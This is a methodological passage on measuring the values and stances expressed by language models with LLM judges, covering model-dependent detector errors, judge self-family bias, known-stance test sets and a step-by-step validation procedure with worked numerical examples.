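The stance of a reply like "Yes" depends on the question. "Yes" opposes immigration when it answers "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", an example question from Bhatia and colleagues. GPT-4o could label this reply correctly because it read the question with the answer. An encoder that reads only the answer cannot, so it will undercount the opinions of models that reply briefly.

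A short reply can also get too many labels. In another sample conversation from Huang and colleagues, the assistant's reply was little more than two shortened product titles. The method extracted helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. A stricter version that looked only for values the assistant stated explicitly found none. Most of the four labels describe what the user asked for or what any competent assistant does, so they do little to distinguish one model from another.

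### Errors that differ between models

Suppose two models both support tradition in 30% of their answers. Model A does so bluntly and model B with many qualifications. The detector finds 80% of A's supportive answers but only 60% of B's, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest for both. It then reports

- model A: 0.80 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 27.5%
- model B: 0.60 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 21.5%

With 1,000 answers from each model, the margin of error for the difference is about ±4 points, so this false 6-point difference would look statistically significant.

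In Fiedler's exam-marking study, such a gap was large enough to reverse a comparison. That study measured correctness, and value labels may behave differently. The agreement figures in the table above can't show whether they do, because each figure pools everything the researchers checked. Parappan and Henao train their classifier to be calibrated within each group of labels, not only overall. An evaluation of language models needs a similar check, with each model as a group.

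### Does a judge favour text like its own?

Huang and colleagues used Claude to label Claude's conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. They warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness, which its training emphasised and which was the most common value they found. They also suggest that Claude may be better at recognising the principles behind its own answers. Both effects are plausible, but Huang and colleagues did not measure either.

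Bhatia and colleagues relabelled 25,000 answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of them. This is good evidence that their results don't depend on which of the two judges they used. It is weaker evidence that judges don't favour models from their own family, because the answers came from Llama and Qwen models. Agreement also doesn't rule out mistakes that both judges make. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, a GPT judge scored GPT-4o and three other models, and GPT-4o did not get the highest score. But the score measured how well a model's advice matched its stated values, so the judge could have lowered GPT-4o's score by detecting too many values in its advice.

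A direct test requires two judges, answers from both judges' model families, and human labels for those answers. The table shows hypothetical errors in each judge's estimate of the share of answers that support benevolence, in percentage points above or below the share based on human labels.

| | Answers by family A | Answers by family B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | +6 | −2 |
| Judge from family B | +1 | +5 |

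On average, the judges overcount by 5.5 points on their own family's answers and undercount by 0.5 points on the other's, which suggests a bias of 6 points towards their own family. If both judges had overcounted on family A and undercounted on family B, the cause would more likely be something about the answers, such as A's warmer style. A judge from a third family avoids the most obvious conflict, but it can still make different errors on different models.

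### Answers written to a known stance

Bhatia and colleagues needed training data with clear stances, so they had Qwen2.5-72B write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They read 100 pairs and found that the answers followed the instructions. The same method can produce test data for a detector, including plenty of opposing answers, which may be rare in a model's ordinary output.

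These answers are easier than most, because the instructions demanded that each one clearly reflect a strong position. Even so, some are ambiguous. One answer written to oppose climate action calls for "balanced approaches that support economic growth", and a reader might take it for moderate support. People should therefore confirm each answer's stance without seeing the instructions that produced it, and the set should include the kinds of answer that cause trouble:

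| Answer to a question about scrapping the festival | Correct label for tradition | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for keeping it | Supports | Missed if the support is mild |
| Argues for scrapping it | Opposes | Supports, because it describes the customs |
| Gives both sides and no verdict | Neutral | Supports |
| Repeats the user's praise of old customs, then argues for scrapping it | Opposes | Supports |
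| Declines to discuss local politics | Refusal | Neutral |
| "Yes." | Opposes | Unrelated |
| Gives the date of the festival | Neutral, or unrelated under a strict definition | Supports |

At least two model families should write the answers, or a detector may score well by recognising one model's style. The minimal pairs described earlier are a useful addition, but passing either test doesn't prove that the detector works on ordinary answers.

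### A procedure

1. **Write down the claim.** "Model A supports tradition more often than model B when people ask about family life" names the models, the value, the questions and the comparison. "Model A is more traditional" does not.
2. **Choose presence or stance.** Presence is enough for a claim about which values come up. A claim about what a model favours needs stance, with separate labels for neutral, unrelated and refused.
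3. **Collect comparable answers.** Give every model the same questions, take several answers to each, and let the answers finish.
4. **Label a random sample from every model.** Shuffle the answers and hide the models' names and the detector's output. Have two people label each answer, with the question in view.
5. **Run the known-stance test.** Look at each kind of answer separately, since a good average can hide a detector that never outputs "neutral".
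6. **Set thresholds on separate data.** The wording of a judge's prompt counts as a setting too. In their study of the circle, Yeste and Rosso chose every setting on validation data and used the test set once.
7. **Correct the totals.** Use each model's own labelled answers, as in the previous section, and calculate the margin of error by resampling questions, because five answers to one question are likely to be similar.
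8. **Repeat the check when something changes.** That includes the models, the questions, the judge and its prompt.

The last step matters even when a new version of a judge seems like an improvement, because a judge that is more accurate overall can still change the comparison if it improves more on one model's answers than on another's. Changes in the prompt's wording can matter too. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* tested several versions of a prompt asking GPT-4o-mini which values it would encourage, and the answers were 92% consistent. The remaining 8% is small for most purposes, but it could matter if the models being compared differ by only a few points.

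A detector also needs a new check once somebody has used it to improve the answers. The same study used the detector to guide a system that rewrote GPT-4o's advice to better match the model's stated values. The detector's score for the match rose from 0.451 to 0.539 after one round of rewriting and 0.577 after two. In blind comparisons, excluding ties, people preferred the rewritten advice to the original 68.0% of the time after one round and 65.2% after two. The rewriting helped, but people saw no further benefit from the second round. The comparisons covered only 60 scenarios, so they could have missed a small benefit. Even so, some of the second round's gain in score may come from changes that don't make the advice better for people.

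### Results that should stop its use

If two people given the same instructions can't agree on the labels much better than chance, the researcher should rewrite the claim or the instructions before testing any detector. Until then, there are no reliable labels to test it against.

If a detector labels answers known to oppose a value as supportive about as often as it labels them correctly, it shouldn't be used for claims about stance, though it may still be good enough to find mentions of the value. A detector that labels most balanced answers as supportive shouldn't be used to compare a cautious model with an outspoken one, even if its overall accuracy is high.

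The most important reason to stop is that the detector's errors differ between models by about as much as the models themselves seem to differ. The researcher can calculate this from the labelled samples:

error gap = (detector's share − people's share for model A) − (detector's share − people's share for model B)

In the example of the blunt model and the cautious one, the detector is 2.5 points too low for A and 8.5 points too low for B. The 6-point gap between these errors accounts for the whole reported difference. With 300 labelled answers per model, the corrected difference would be close to zero, with a margin of about ±7 points. The human labels alone would give almost the same margin, so the detector adds very little. The researcher should report the figures from the human labels, or label more answers, and make no claim about which model supports tradition more.
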